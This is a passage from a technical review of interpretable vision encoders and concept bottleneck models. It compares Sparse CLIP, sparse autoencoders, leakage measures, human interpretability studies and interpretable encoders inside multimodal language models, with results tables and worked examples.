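The large models use ViT-L/14 and were trained for about six passes through 2.2 billion image-text pairs. Their output vectors have 55,296 entries, 72 times the usual 768. With the logit scale limited to 50, about 365 entries (0.66%) are active for a typical image. A sparser model, with a limit of 40, has 0.47% active. The table gives zero-shot accuracies on the six general classification tests, including ObjectNet, which shows household objects from odd angles and in unusual places.

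| Test | Dense CLIP | Sparse CLIP | Accuracy gap (points) | Relative excess error | Accuracy gap, sparser model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78.0% | 77.1% | 0.9 | 4% | 1.0 |
| ImageNet-V2 | 71.5% | 70.2% | 1.3 | 5% | 1.9 |
| ImageNet Sketch | 67.1% | 66.5% | 0.6 | 2% | 1.0 |
| ImageNet-R | 90.6% | 91.0% | −0.4 | −4% | −0.1 |
| ObjectNet | 75.9% | 77.2% | −1.3 | −5% | −0.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 67.8% | 71.9% | −4.1 | −13% | −3.1 |
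| Average | 75.1% | 75.6% | −0.5 | −2% | 0.0 |

Sparse CLIP's half-point gain in the average depends on ImageNet-A. Without that dataset, it trails by 0.2 points. Its accuracy deficit on ImageNet is more than three times the unpaired standard error, so the choice of test images is unlikely to explain it. Differences between training runs might explain it, and Qin and colleagues report no repeated runs that would rule this out.

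Average accuracy on six fine-grained tests rises from 80.4% to 81.0%. Most of that gain comes from aircraft, where accuracy rises from 50.8% to 53.7%. The sparser model scores 48.5% on aircraft, and a five-point difference between two such similar models suggests that the aircraft result is not very stable.

The models differ more clearly on tasks that involve whole scenes or single objects.

| Task on MS COCO photographs | Dense CLIP | Sparse CLIP | Sparser model |
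|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking a correct caption first, given a photograph | 62.7% | 59.9% | 57.0% |
| Ranking the right photograph first, given a caption | 45.5% | 43.7% | 41.8% |
| Naming the object inside a marked box | 53.3% | 55.5% | 56.0% |

As sparsity increases, the models get worse at retrieval but better at naming a single object. Qin and colleagues suggest that the sparse models focus on the main subject of a picture, whereas COCO captions often mention several things. The relative excess error on caption search is 8% for Sparse CLIP and 15% for the sparser model. The concept bottleneck MM-CBM lost about five times as many points on the same task, although it was built on a different CLIP model.

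### Extra parameters and the memory ceiling

The longer output adds about 42 million parameters to the image encoder, or 14%. Qin and colleagues say they cannot tell whether the gains come from these parameters or from sparsity. In the small-scale study, widening without ReLU did not help, but this does not rule out the parameters as the cause. Without ReLU, the wider output is only a linear function of the 768 numbers that feed it, so the extra parameters can express almost nothing new. A better control would be a dense CLIP with 42 million more parameters in its ordinary layers, or roughly three more transformer layers. If that model scored higher than the present baseline, the accuracy gap would grow.

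The limit on the logit scale is another possible confound. Qin and colleagues do not report a dense model with the same limits as the sparse ones, so some of the retrieval loss could come from the limit itself.

Memory limits how far the method can scale. To compute the contrastive loss, the training computers have to exchange the output vectors for the whole batch. The small-scale study used batches of 32,768 pairs. At 55,296 entries each, the image vectors alone contain 1.8 billion numbers, compared with 25 million at the usual length. Qin and colleagues could make the vectors at most 72 times the usual length on GPUs with 80 gigabytes of memory. A larger encoder would leave less memory for long vectors, which the small models needed to keep their accuracy.

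### Two training scales without a scaling curve

The small and large runs do not establish that sparse training works better at scale, because they differed in several ways that could have changed the accuracy gap. The large run used a bigger network, smaller image patches, about 150 times as many distinct pairs and a larger expansion of the output. It also processed about 13 billion pairs in total, counting repeats, against 450 million at the small scale. The small-scale study was designed to choose a training recipe, so it varied the recipe at one size and did not track the gap across sizes.

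Sparse CLIP shows that a gap of about one point on ImageNet is achievable with 2.2 billion image-text pairs, but because it has only one large encoder size, it doesn't show whether the gap shrinks with scale. That would require using the same recipe at several sizes, with a dense counterpart for each. No larger version or independent replication appears to have been published by early December 2026.

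Most recent work still starts from trained encoders. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (Kubaty, Marszałek et al., 2026) introduces CEDAR, which learns a rotation of CLIP's vectors that concentrates most of each vector in a few entries, without adding entries. The rotation preserves the similarities between vectors, and information is lost only when CEDAR drops the smaller entries. *A General Concept-based Decomposition for Vision-Language Embeddings* (Peirone, Pistilli et al., 2026) introduces GRACE, which rebuilds each image vector from the text vectors of a few named concepts. Because CLIP's image and text vectors occupy different regions of the shared space, GRACE is trained to preserve the similarities between images instead of copying each vector exactly. Both methods take much less compute than training a new CLIP.

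### Sparse autoencoders fitted to a finished CLIP

The main post-hoc comparison in Qin and colleagues' paper uses a sparse autoencoder from a public collection described in *Prisma* (Joseph, Suresh and colleagues, 2025). The autoencoder, trained on one pass through ImageNet, converts the internal features of a ViT-B/32 CLIP into a vector with 49,152 entries. Qin and colleagues replaced CLIP's features with the autoencoder's reconstruction and repeated the zero-shot tests. Accuracy fell from 68.8% to 67.5% on ImageNet, from 57.5% to 56.6% on the six-test average, and from 71.1% to 69.5% on the fine-grained average. The largest loss was 3.8 points, on flowers.

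On ImageNet, the relative excess error is 4% for both methods, although these losses of one to two points look worse than Sparse CLIP's results. Sparse CLIP's advantage comes from the other tests. The comparison is also uneven because the autoencoder was fitted to a smaller model and trained on about 1.3 million images without captions. A fairer comparison would use an autoencoder fitted to the dense ViT-L/14 baseline with the same web images.

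Results also vary between autoencoders. Joseph and colleagues found that, on the last layer of CLIP, an autoencoder that kept 64 features active slightly lowered the model's loss, from 6.762 to 6.758, while another averaging 386 active features raised it to 6.785. They suggest that a reconstruction can remove noise. The autoencoder in Qin and colleagues' comparison had more than 900 active features per image, and the 64-feature one might have lost less accuracy.

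*Improving Sparse Autoencoder with Dynamic Attention* (2026) reports higher accuracy than CLIP on satellite photographs and textures, using reconstructions from only 10 or 50 concepts per class. However, the method chooses those concepts from the training images of each class, which gives it information that zero-shot CLIP lacks.

### What Clarity measures

Sparse CLIP has no reconstruction to check, so Qin and colleagues compared its features with those of autoencoders using a measure called Clarity. For each feature, they took every image on which it is active, embedded the images with OpenAI's CLIP, and averaged the cosine similarity over all pairs. If a feature is active on three images whose pairwise similarities are 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6, it scores 0.7. Clarity is the average of these scores over all features that are active on at least two images. The table includes a second autoencoder,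 which Daujotas fitted to the CLIP encoder of an image generator.

| Features | Clarity, ImageNet | Clarity, web images | Active features per image, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (whole dataset) | 0.485 | 0.422 | – |
| Prisma autoencoder | 0.519 | 0.509 | 916 |
| Daujotas's autoencoder | 0.521 | 0.450 | over 10,000 |
| Sparse CLIP | 0.549 | 0.542 | 469 |
| Sparser model | 0.559 | 0.557 | 344 |

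Sparse CLIP scores highest on both datasets, but part of its lead may come from sparsity itself. A feature that is weakly active on a large share of images will score close to the whole-dataset figure, even if the images that activate it most strongly have an obvious theme. The threshold for counting a feature as active was only 0.001, so this weak activity counts in full.

Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025) proposed Clarity in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*. They used only the images that activate a feature most strongly, cropped to the relevant region. In their user studies, the correlations between their computed measures and human judgements were above 0.74. That result may not hold for Qin and colleagues' version, which uses whole images and includes weak activations. Dreyer and colleagues also have separate measures for features that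 mix several themes and for features that duplicate each other, neither of which Qin and colleagues report.

Clarity can also undervalue a good feature. One of Sparse CLIP's features responds to photographs of dogs, abstract dog logos and the written word "dog". A person would name it immediately, but its images look less alike than those of a feature that responds only to one breed photographed on grass.

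Some of the gain in interpretability may not require training CLIP from scratch. *The Multi-Faceted Monosemanticity in Multimodal Representations* (Yan, Cui et al., 2025) used the contrastive loss to train a small non-negative network on top of an already trained ViT-B/32 CLIP. On a similarity measure related to Clarity, the network's features scored 0.161 for images, compared with 0.120 for a sparse autoencoder and 0.113 for CLIP's own features. For text, the scores were 0.592, 0.244 and 0.451, in the same order. On the same encoder, then, non-negative features trained with the contrastive loss did better than features trained for reconstruction, and they took a small fraction of the compute needed to train a new CLIP. The comparison did not measure classification accuracy, so it doesn't show whether this method would also keep the accuracy gap small.

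## Whether the model stays interpretable when the gap closes

A concept bottleneck can match a linear probe's accuracy without being easier to understand. A large enough bank of random concepts can also match the probe, so a small accuracy gap is encouraging only if the concepts in the explanation are what the model detects in the image.

### Why a wide bottleneck can match any linear probe

Let z be an image's feature vector, a list of d numbers, and give each of k concepts its own list of d numbers. With these concept vectors as the rows of a matrix W_C, the concept scores are s = W_C z. Suppose the concept vectors span the feature space, meaning that any list of d numbers is some weighted sum of them. A linear probe scores a class by wᵀz + b. Since w is itself a list of d numbers, there are weights v for which w = W_Cᵀv, and so

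wᵀz + b = (W_Cᵀv)ᵀz + b = vᵀ(W_C z) + b = vᵀs + b.

The last expression is a linear classifier on the concept scores, and it gives every image exactly the same score as the probe. Repeating the step for each class reproduces the whole probe. The argument doesn't depend on which words are attached to the concept vectors.

For example, suppose an encoder has two features, z₁ and z₂, and the bottleneck uses two arbitrary concepts, "teapot" with the vector (2, 1) and "Thursday" with the vector (1, 1). A probe scores "puffin" by 3z₁ − z₂. The bottleneck can compute the same score as 4 × teapot − 5 × Thursday, because 4 × (2, 1) − 5 × (1, 1) = (3, −1). An image with features (0.6, 0.2) has a teapot score of 1.4 and a Thursday score of 0.8, and both formulas give a puffin score of 1.6. The bottleneck is as accurate as the probe, but it explains the prediction by the image scoring higher on "teapot"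 than on "Thursday".

Srivastava, Yan and Weng (2024), in *VLG-CBM*, also worked out what happens with fewer concepts than features. If the concept vectors are random draws from a normal distribution, the best linear classifier on their scores differs from the probe's score by an expected squared error of at most

λ_max × (1 − k/d) × ‖w‖² when k < d, and 0 when k ≥ d.

Here λ_max is the largest variance of the features in any direction. On average, k random directions capture a fraction k/d of w's squared length, so the bound falls steadily as concepts are added.

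This affects comparisons between encoders, because the number of features, d, varies. A list of 600 arbitrary concepts could reproduce every probe on the 512 features of CLIP's ViT-B/16, but not every probe on the 1,024 features of its ResNet-50. A difference between the two encoders' accuracy gaps might therefore reflect the number of features rather than the quality of the concepts.

### What leaks through a concept score

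Leakage is information about the class that passes through concept scores but is not part of what the concepts mean. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, define it as

I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c),

where y is the class, c the true concept labels and ĉ the model's concept scores. H measures the uncertainty that remains about the class. Leakage is thus how much the model's scores reveal about the class to someone who already knows the true concepts.

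Suppose two equally common species of tern both have orange bills. The true label for "orange bill" is 1 for both, which leaves one bit of uncertainty about the species. If the model gives the first species a score of 0.9 and the second a score of 0.7, the score identifies the species, so the leakage is one bit. A user would read both scores as "orange bill present" and not know that the difference between them decided the prediction.

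Makonnen and colleagues estimate leakage by training one classifier on the true concepts and another on the true concepts plus the model's scores, then comparing their losses. On synthetic data with a controlled amount of leakage, the estimates mostly rose and fell as they should, but a few were negative, which is impossible for true leakage.

Rounding each score to yes or no would stop the leak in the tern example. In *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models*, Park (2026) compared soft concepts, which keep the model's probabilities, with hard ones, which are only yes or no. Hard concepts lowered accuracy by 0.3 points on the CUB bird photographs, 0.8 on CIFAR-10 and 1.3 on CIFAR-100, and the difference on CUB was smaller than the variation between runs. Park's own model also uses yes-or-no concepts but learns which ones tend to occur together. It beat the soft version on all three datasets,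 by 4.8 points on CUB, so discarding the probabilities does not have to reduce accuracy. But the accuracies on CIFAR-10 were only about 70%, far below those of bottlenecks built on CLIP, so the effect on accuracy could be different with a foundation encoder. Makonnen and colleagues also note, from earlier work, that hard concepts can leak too, though less than soft ones.

### Random concepts and a fixed number of concepts

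Since a wide bank of random concepts can do well, Srivastava and colleagues limit how many concepts each class can use. Their measure, the number of effective concepts (NEC), is

NEC = non-zero weights in the final layer / number of classes.

They compared models at an NEC of 5, few enough concepts for a person to check, and also averaged accuracy over six NEC levels from 5 to 30. Their own model, VLG-CBM, starts with a language model's list of visual features for each class. An object detector, Grounding DINO, draws boxes around the features it finds in the training images, and the concept layer learns from the results. The random baseline replaces the concept layer with random weights and trains only the final layer. All the models in this table use CLIP's ResNet-50.

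| Concept layer | ImageNet, NEC 5 | ImageNet, average | CUB, NEC 5 | CUB, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 18.0% | 39.6% | 25.4% | 40.1% |
| LaBo | 24.3% | 45.5% | 42.0% | 59.3% |
| Label-free CBM | 52.9% | 62.2% | 31.4% | 52.7% |
| VLG-CBM | 59.7% | 62.7% | 60.4% | 66.0% |

Holding sparsity constant makes the accuracy gaps much larger. In Rao and colleagues' comparison, a linear probe on this encoder scored 73.3% on ImageNet, and Label-free CBM trailed it by 5.8 points. With sparsity held constant, Label-free CBM trails the same probe by 11.1 points on average over the six sparsity levels and by 20.4 at an NEC of 5. VLG-CBM trails by 10.6 points on average and by 13.6 at an NEC of 5. LaBo's gap grows from 4.4 points to 49.0 at an NEC of 5, but this is a harsh test for LaBo. It has no sparsity control of its own, so Srivastava and colleagues had to fit a new sparse layer to its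 concept scores.

A low NEC lowers the accuracy of random concepts, as it is mainly meant to, but much less when the encoder has already learned the classes. When Srivastava and colleagues used a ResNet-18 pretrained on the CUB bird dataset, random concepts scored 68.9% on CUB at an NEC of 5, compared with 53.5% for Label-free CBM and 75.8% for VLG-CBM. With a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, random concepts reached 41.5% on ImageNet, compared with 18.0% with CLIP's ResNet-50. VLG-CBM reached 73.2%, about 3 points below a standard ResNet-50. Features that already separate the classes evidently help meaningless concepts as well as meaningful ones. As encoders improve, a small gap at a fixed NEC may therefore become weaker evidence that the concepts matter, unless researchers also report the random baseline.

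Similarly, shuffling the descriptions in Zang and colleagues' zero-shot tests did not lower accuracy by much, and neither did using random prototypes in *What Do Scan-Derived Class Prototypes Add?*, so high accuracy may not show that a model relies on the content of its descriptions or prototypes.

Showing a user only the most important concepts doesn't solve the problem either, because the list can leave out much of what decided the prediction. On CUB, Srivastava and colleagues kept only the five largest weights for each class. This changed 0.12% of predictions for VLG-CBM, which they had trained at an NEC of 5, but 49% for Label-free CBM and 81% for LaBo, neither of which had such a limit.

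NEC limits the number of concepts but not what information each concept's score carries. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026) reports that VLG-CBM still leaks, because its detector, like MM-CBM's, searches an image only for the features listed for the image's correct class. If only the puffin's list includes "triangular orange beak", only puffin photographs can receive that label, and the concept layer can learn to predict it from any feature that identifies a puffin. With a few such concepts per class, a model could be very accurate at an NEC of 5 while its explanations only restated the class in different words.

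### Sparsity held constant as the encoder changes

Srivastava and colleagues' main experiments do not test a range of encoder sizes. The closest test with named concepts is by Du and colleagues, who compared two CLIP encoders at about 30 concepts per class. The relative excess error was lower with the larger encoder on ImageNet but higher on the other four datasets. The two encoders differ in architecture as well as size.

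The accuracy gap for DINO-QPM, which uses five unnamed features per class, shows no steady trend across three sizes of DINOv2. Its relative excess error over the published probes on CUB was 39% at Small, 13% at Base and 42% at Large. No published study appears to have varied the size of one encoder family while holding NEC constant for named concepts and testing random concepts at every size.

In *ANYBOTTLE*, Stammer, Rao and colleagues (2026) limit the total number of concepts. They train a black-box classifier on a frozen encoder, then build a concept bottleneck by repeatedly adding the sparse-autoencoder feature that best explains the remaining differences between the two models' predictions. Averaged over six image datasets with 7 to 102 classes, the bottleneck used 145 concepts and trailed the black box by 0.4 points. When they chose concepts at random, it used 231 and trailed by 2.1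 points. The black box is a two-layer network, a stronger baseline than a linear probe.

A small bank is easier to inspect, but its concepts aren't necessarily meaningful. A bottleneck can copy a linear probe for ten classes with only ten directions, the probe's own weight vectors. Stammer and colleagues also adjust the autoencoder so that its reconstructions preserve the black box's predictions, which could push its features towards the classes. They acknowledge that their method selects concepts for agreeing with the black box rather than for being correct, so it would reproduce any shortcut the black box uses. All the image experiments used the same encoder, so they don't show how many concepts a larger encoder would need.

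### Do foundation models supply good concept labels?

Most recent bottlenecks get their concept labels from CLIP or another vision-language model instead of from people. In *If Concept Bottlenecks are the Question, are Foundation Models the Answer?*, Debole, Barbiero and colleagues (2026) tested the quality of these labels on three datasets that already had reliable concept labels. Shapes3d contains computer-generated scenes with 42 concepts, and the task is to detect a red pill-shaped object. CelebA contains photographs of celebrities with 39 concepts, such as glasses and hair colour, and the task is to predict the person's recorded gender. CUB has 112 concepts for its 200 bird species. Every model used the same expert list of concepts, so the choice of words could not affect the results.

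Label quality varied greatly. On CUB, 97% of Grounding DINO's positive labels were right (precision), and it found 90% of the true concepts (recall). CLIP's precision was 53% and its recall 58%. On CelebA, the best labeller was LLaVA, a model that answers questions about images, with 69% precision and 67% recall. On Shapes3d, CLIP was the best but reached only 32% precision and 30% recall, perhaps because these artificial scenes look unlike its training images.

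Debole and colleagues then trained bottlenecks on the different labels. The table gives each model's F1 score for the class, followed by its average AUROC for the concepts. F1 combines precision and recall, and a perfect score is 1.

| Source of concepts | Shapes3d, class / concepts | CelebA, class / concepts | CUB, class / concepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.69 / 0.91 |
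| LLaVA labels | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.95 / 0.51 | 0.66 / 0.43 |
| LaBo (CLIP) | 0.76 / 0.31 | 0.97 / 0.38 | 0.27 / 0.25 |
| Label-free CBM (CLIP) | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.68 / 0.25 |
| VLG-CBM (Grounding DINO) | 0.52 / 0.24 | 0.98 / 0.32 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

Class accuracy was a poor guide to concept accuracy. On CUB, Label-free CBM nearly matched the class accuracy of the model trained on expert labels, at 0.68 against 0.69, but its concept score was 0.25 against 0.91. On CelebA, all three published bottlenecks were better than the expert-label model at predicting the class but far worse at predicting the concepts. Oddly, many of the concept scores are below 0.5, the AUROC that guessing normally gives, so they are probably more reliable for comparing the models than as absolute measures of quality.

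To measure leakage, Debole and colleagues ranked the concepts from least to most correlated with the class. They trained one simple classifier on the true labels of the first few concepts and another on the model's scores for the same concepts, then gradually added more concepts. If the scores predict the class better than the true labels do, they must contain extra information about the class. Expert labels reduced leakage but did not prevent it. On a scale from 0 to 1, leakage on CelebA was 0.41 with expert labels, 0.42 for LaBo, 0.53 for Label-free CBM, 0.92 for VLG-CBM and 0.99 with LLaVA's labels.

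On CUB, all models without expert labels had leakage of 0.02 or less, but this doesn't show that their explanations are sound. The measure detects leakage only where the model's scores predict the class better than the true labels do, and CUB's true labels are enough to identify the species. Debole and colleagues also warn that models with low class accuracy tend to show little leakage.

The published bottlenecks were less accurate on CUB in these tests than in their original papers, which used up to ten thousand concepts. Debole and colleagues suggest that a longer list lets more class information through, which is consistent with the spanning argument. They did not test whether larger encoders or labellers produce better concepts, though they think bigger vision-language models might. The labellers they used are old by late-2026 standards, so current models would probably do better, at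 least on ordinary photographs.

### The argument that there was never a bottleneck

Better labels would not necessarily stop leakage. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025) argue in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* that the usual training method doesn't enforce a bottleneck. It rewards each concept score for predicting its concept but doesn't penalise the score for containing other information. A score could even encode the entire image and still satisfy the training objective. They call such a score sufficient for the concept but not minimal.

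This also undermines user corrections. Software for these models typically replaces a wrong score with a fixed value, such as the 95th percentile of that concept's training scores if the concept is present. If the old score also carried information about the species, the replacement erases it, so correcting a concept could turn a right answer into a wrong one.

Almudévar and colleagues' remedy, the Minimal CBM, penalizes any part of a score that the true concept label cannot predict. For a yes-or-no concept, the penalty is in effect the squared distance between the score and a target of 3 if the concept is present or −3 if it is absent. The model also adds random noise to the scores, which obscures small differences. In the tern example, training would pull both species' "orange bill" scores towards 3, and the difference between them would disappear.

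The model would then be unable to tell the two terns apart, unless another concept on the list distinguished them. When leakage was compensating for an incomplete concept list, removing the leakage should widen the accuracy gap. A larger encoder would not help much, since it cannot add the missing concepts.

### A defence of leakage

*In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) accepts that leakage can do harm but argues against trying to eliminate it. Concept lists are nearly always incomplete in practice, and a model restricted to an incomplete list may be too inaccurate to use. The paper calls leakage benign if the extra information makes up for what the concept list lacks and stays separate from the part of the model that changes when a user corrects a concept.

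To encourage this, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures the model's error in predicting the class after all the concepts have been set to their true values, so the model is trained to stay accurate after corrections. The main test used CUB with only 22 concepts and compared a hybrid model with a standard bottleneck trained to avoid leakage. The hybrid had one score for each concept and 500 more activations with no assigned meaning.

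| Measure | Hybrid model | Bottleneck trained to avoid leakage |
|---|---|---|
| Class accuracy | 73.3% | 47.6% |
| Average AUROC for the concepts | 0.937 | 0.939 |

The hybrid also improved when users corrected its concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five largest weights for each class in the hybrid and the leak-free model, and on average 4.3 of the five were the same. Two leak-free models trained from different random starts shared 4.5. Without the extra loss, the hybrid shared only 2.0 with the leak-free model. On this evidence, Espinosa Zarlenga asks why people should call only one of the two models interpretable.

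The five largest weights may explain only a small part of a prediction, as Srivastava and colleagues found in a deletion test on other models. The hybrid gains 25.7 points of accuracy, and since both models detect the 22 concepts about equally well, most of that gain presumably comes from the 500 unnamed activations. Deleting those activations and counting the changed predictions would show how much the hybrid depends on them.

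A leak-free model's class score is a sum of contributions from named concepts, so those concepts explain its predictions, even if the list is incomplete and the predictions are often wrong. This contradicts Espinosa Zarlenga's further argument that no model, leaky or not, can fully explain its predictions with an incomplete list. In the hybrid, the named concepts explain only part of the score.

The better model depends on what the explanation is for. The hybrid suits a radiologist who wants accurate predictions and a way to correct them, but an auditor who needs to know every reason for a decision would learn less from it. When measuring the accuracy gap, the hybrid is best treated as a partly black-box model, because it narrows the gap by relaxing the interpretability constraint. Espinosa Zarlenga also accepts two safety concerns as legitimate but sets them aside. Leaked information can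 make corrections unreliable when new images differ from the training data, and it can carry shortcuts.

### How well people understand the encoder's features

Even a classifier without leakage can be hard to follow if it relies on encoder features that people misunderstand. *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, from May 2026, compared the features of two supervised transformers and four foundation encoders in a human study. The researchers fitted a sparse autoencoder to the last layer of each model. For each of 559 images, they selected the three autoencoder features that contributed most to a linear classifier's prediction. They analyzed 13,400 responses from the 377 participants who passed the quality checks.

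Participants saw nine photographs that strongly activated a feature, heat maps of where it responded, and a synthetic image designed to activate it. Some then clicked where they expected the feature to respond in a new photograph, while others described the feature in a few words. In the table, a click score of 50 is chance level and 100 is the maximum. Plausibility is the CLIP similarity between the descriptions and the image regions that activate the feature, and agreement is the similarity between different people's descriptions. Every model is Base size except the one marked Small.

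| Model | Click score | Plausibility | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, Small | 80.3 | 0.274 | 0.493 |
| Supervised | 86.0 | 0.273 | 0.519 |
| DINOv2 | 71.0 | 0.259 | 0.433 |
| DINOv3 | 79.6 | 0.260 | 0.458 |
| CLIP | 79.7 | 0.266 | 0.440 |
| SigLIP | 71.4 | 0.253 | 0.443 |

All four foundation encoders scored below the supervised model of the same size on all three measures. Participants were most confident in their descriptions of DINOv2's features, even though it had the lowest click score and the lowest agreement.

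None of the correlations between interpretability and task performance was significant, but some were sizeable. The rank correlation between ImageNet accuracy and the click score was −0.48, and the correlation between plausibility and performance on segmentation, the task of labelling every pixel, was −0.77. The researchers conclude that capability and interpretability are largely independent. But with only six models, a correlation has to exceed roughly 0.8 in magnitude to be significant, so the results are compatible with either independence or a fairly strong trade-off.

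Locality, the degree to which a feature responds to a small part of the image, was a better predictor of the click score, with a correlation of 0.91. DINOv3, whose training explicitly encourages local features, scored 8.6 points higher than DINOv2 on the clicking task, so newer and more accurate encoders do not have to be harder to understand.

The study's only size comparison is between the two supervised models. The larger one scored 5.7 points higher on clicking and about the same on plausibility. A 2023 human study by Roland Zimmermann, Thomas Klein and Wieland Brendel covered nine models and found that more capable ones were not necessarily more interpretable. Participants in that study chose between two images, and the 2026 researchers showed that they could often choose correctly by elimination. With example images that revealed almost nothing about the feature, people were still right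 60.0% of the time for a ResNet-50 and 53.6% for a ViT-B/32, when guessing would give 50%. Correcting for this reversed the order of the two models.

These findings matter most for classifiers that reuse frozen features. The concepts in DN-CBM and in Stammer and colleagues' bottleneck come from sparse autoencoders and are much like the features in the study, and many prototype classifiers use DINOv2. Even if these classifiers have simple final layers, users could misjudge what the features respond to, and DINOv2's results suggest that they might not notice. Replacing a supervised encoder with a foundation encoder could therefore raise a classifier's accuracy while making its explanations harder to understand.

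However, the study tested the features of ordinary encoders, not interpretable-by-design models, and a constraint inside the encoder can change the features. ALOE's localization scores held steady as its students grew more accurate, and Sparse CLIP's features beat those of sparse autoencoders on Clarity. Neither measure tests whether a person can say what a feature responds to or predict where it will respond in a new photograph.

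## What the trend implies for multimodal systems

CLIP and its successors also supply the visual input to multimodal language models, which take a picture and a question and reply in text. Since interpretable encoders now lose little accuracy on ImageNet, developers could use one in these models. But most of the computation behind an answer would still happen in the language model.

### From the image to the answer

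Suppose a user uploads a photograph and asks what the tennis player is holding. The encoder cuts the photograph into patches and turns each one into a feature vector. An adapter, usually a two-layer network, converts these vectors to the length that the language model uses for words. The language model processes the converted vectors like extra words beside the question, combines them with the question over many layers, and writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time.

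An interpretable encoder explains only the first of these steps. It can show that a "racket" feature is active, or which pixels activated it, but not whether the language model used that feature. A language model trained on a lot of text about tennis could answer "a racket" from the question alone.

Three recent systems put an interpretable encoder in this position, and they make different parts readable.

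| Part of the system | Sparse CLIP with Llama | ALOE with Gemma | CFM with Gemma |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image encoder | Output features have names | Pixel contributions to each feature are computed by the encoder itself | Output features have names and locations |
| Adapter and language model | Opaque | Post-hoc explanation | Opaque |
| What a user can do | Edit features and watch the answer change | See a heat map for each word of the answer | Edit concepts and watch the caption change |

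In the first two systems, the encoder holds at most about 4% of the parameters.

### Sparse CLIP with Llama 3.1 8B

Qin and colleagues connected their sparse encoders to Llama 3.1 8B, an open language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters. They first trained only the adapter, then trained the adapter and the language model together on 2.5 million questions about images. They did the same with their dense CLIP, so the comparison is unusually well matched. The four benchmarks test the models on university-level problems (MMMU), science diagrams (AI2D) and text in photographs (TextVQA), and check whether they report objects that are not there (POPE).

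| Benchmark | Dense CLIP | Sparse CLIP | Sparser model | Gap, Sparse CLIP (points) | Gap, sparser model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMMU | 39.6 | 40.8 | 41.7 | −1.2 | −2.1 |
| AI2D | 67.2 | 66.4 | 70.6 | 0.8 | −3.4 |
| TextVQA | 48.9 | 51.3 | 48.5 | −2.4 | 0.4 |
| POPE | 80.8 | 82.0 | 80.7 | −1.2 | 0.1 |
| Average | 59.1 | 60.1 | 60.4 | −1.0 | −1.3 |

Both sparse models score about a point higher on average. The sparser one had done worst at matching photographs with captions, but that weakness evidently did not carry over to answering questions, perhaps because the language model was trained to work with its features.

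The lead itself is less certain. The two sparse models differ by 4.2 points on AI2D, more than either differs from the dense one, which suggests that much of the variation comes from training. MMMU's usual validation set has only 900 questions, so a difference between two models scoring near 40% has an unpaired standard error of about 2.3 points. The adapters may also differ in size. If the adapter's hidden layer had 4,096 units, the width of Llama's vectors, its first layer would need about 226 million weights for a sparse vector of 55,296 entries, compared with 3 million for the usual 768. The experiment also used only one encoder size and one language model, so it can't show a trend with scale.

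Named features allow a test that a dense encoder does not. If the language model relies on the "dog" feature, switching that feature off should change its answer. Qin and colleagues tried this on all 50,000 ImageNet validation images, asking the model for a short description of the main subject. For each image, they used the text encoder to find the features most active for the correct label and set them to zero. They then chose another label at random and raised its top features to a fixed strength.

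The answers shifted from the correct label towards the new one, and shifted further as more features were edited. In individual examples, the model described a dog as a cat, and suppressing "password" stopped it from mentioning a password. This is evidence that the features affect what the language model writes, which a heat map of the encoder could not establish.

Qin and colleagues treated abnormally long replies as a sign that strong edits had broken the model. At high strengths, these replies became much more common as the number of edited features grew. The best compromise was a strength of 2 with only one or two features changed. The model probably failed because forcing several features to high values creates a combination that no real photograph produces, so the language model never learned to handle it. Steering is therefore a useful check on a single concept, but a poor way to test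 an explanation that involves many concepts.

### ALOE's encoder with Gemma 9B

Maser and colleagues instead used an encoder that traces its features back to pixels but doesn't name them. They paired a converted SigLIP 2 with Google's Gemma, at 9 billion parameters, and asked which part of the picture led to each word. For a caption about a man playing tennis, the map for "man" highlights the player and the one for "racket" highlights the racket.

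The method has two stages. AttnLRP, the post-hoc method that served as a baseline for ALOE's classifiers, passes the score of the chosen word backwards through the language model and divides it among the visual features. The encoder's own map W(x) then divides each feature's share among the pixels. In simplified form, if v = W(x)x is the vector of visual features and AttnLRP describes the word's score as rᵀv, the pixel contributions are the separate terms of

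rᵀW(x)x.

The encoder supplies W(x) and the post-hoc method supplies r, so the map is only as faithful as r. In an invented example with two visual features, the racket's pixels contribute 1.5 to the first feature and 0.2 to the second, while the court's pixels contribute 0.5 and 0.8, so v = (2, 1). The language model uses only the first feature for the word "racket", so r should be (1, 0), which gives the racket 1.5 of the score and the court 0.5. If AttnLRP instead returns r = (0.5, 1), the total is still 2, but the racket gets 0.95 and the court 1.05. The map then credits the court more than the racket, even though the encoder's part of the calculation is correct.

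Maser and colleagues call these experiments preliminary. They support them with examples, including failures, rather than benchmark scores, and leave a fully interpretable multimodal model to future work. The accuracy gap of such a model is therefore unknown. The small gaps on ImageNet are a poor guide to it because a language model takes the vectors of individual patches as input, and ALOE's original version copied those less well. The later multi-resolution version would be the more natural starting point for a multimodal system.

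### CFM on captions and segmentation

*CFM* (Wittenmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2026) builds a concept layer for tasks beyond classification. Concept bottlenecks such as DN-CBM describe the whole image with one list of concepts. CFM, short for concept foundation model, makes a separate list for each image patch, so it can be used for tasks that depend on where a concept appears.

CFM starts with a frozen CLIP encoder, whose patch vectors are noisy. A small added layer smooths them by averaging patches that DINO, an ancestor of DINOv3, would treat as similar. A sparse autoencoder then rewrites each patch vector F as about 12 active concepts out of 8,192. Its training loss is

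Σ_j ‖reconstruction from the first l_j concepts − F‖²,

where the cut-offs l_j run from a small group of concepts to the full list. Because the first group has to reconstruct the vector alone, it tends to learn broad concepts such as "motor car", and later groups add details such as "alloy wheels". If a broad concept is active in at least 75% of the patches where a detailed one is active, weighted by how strongly, CFM records the broad concept as its parent.

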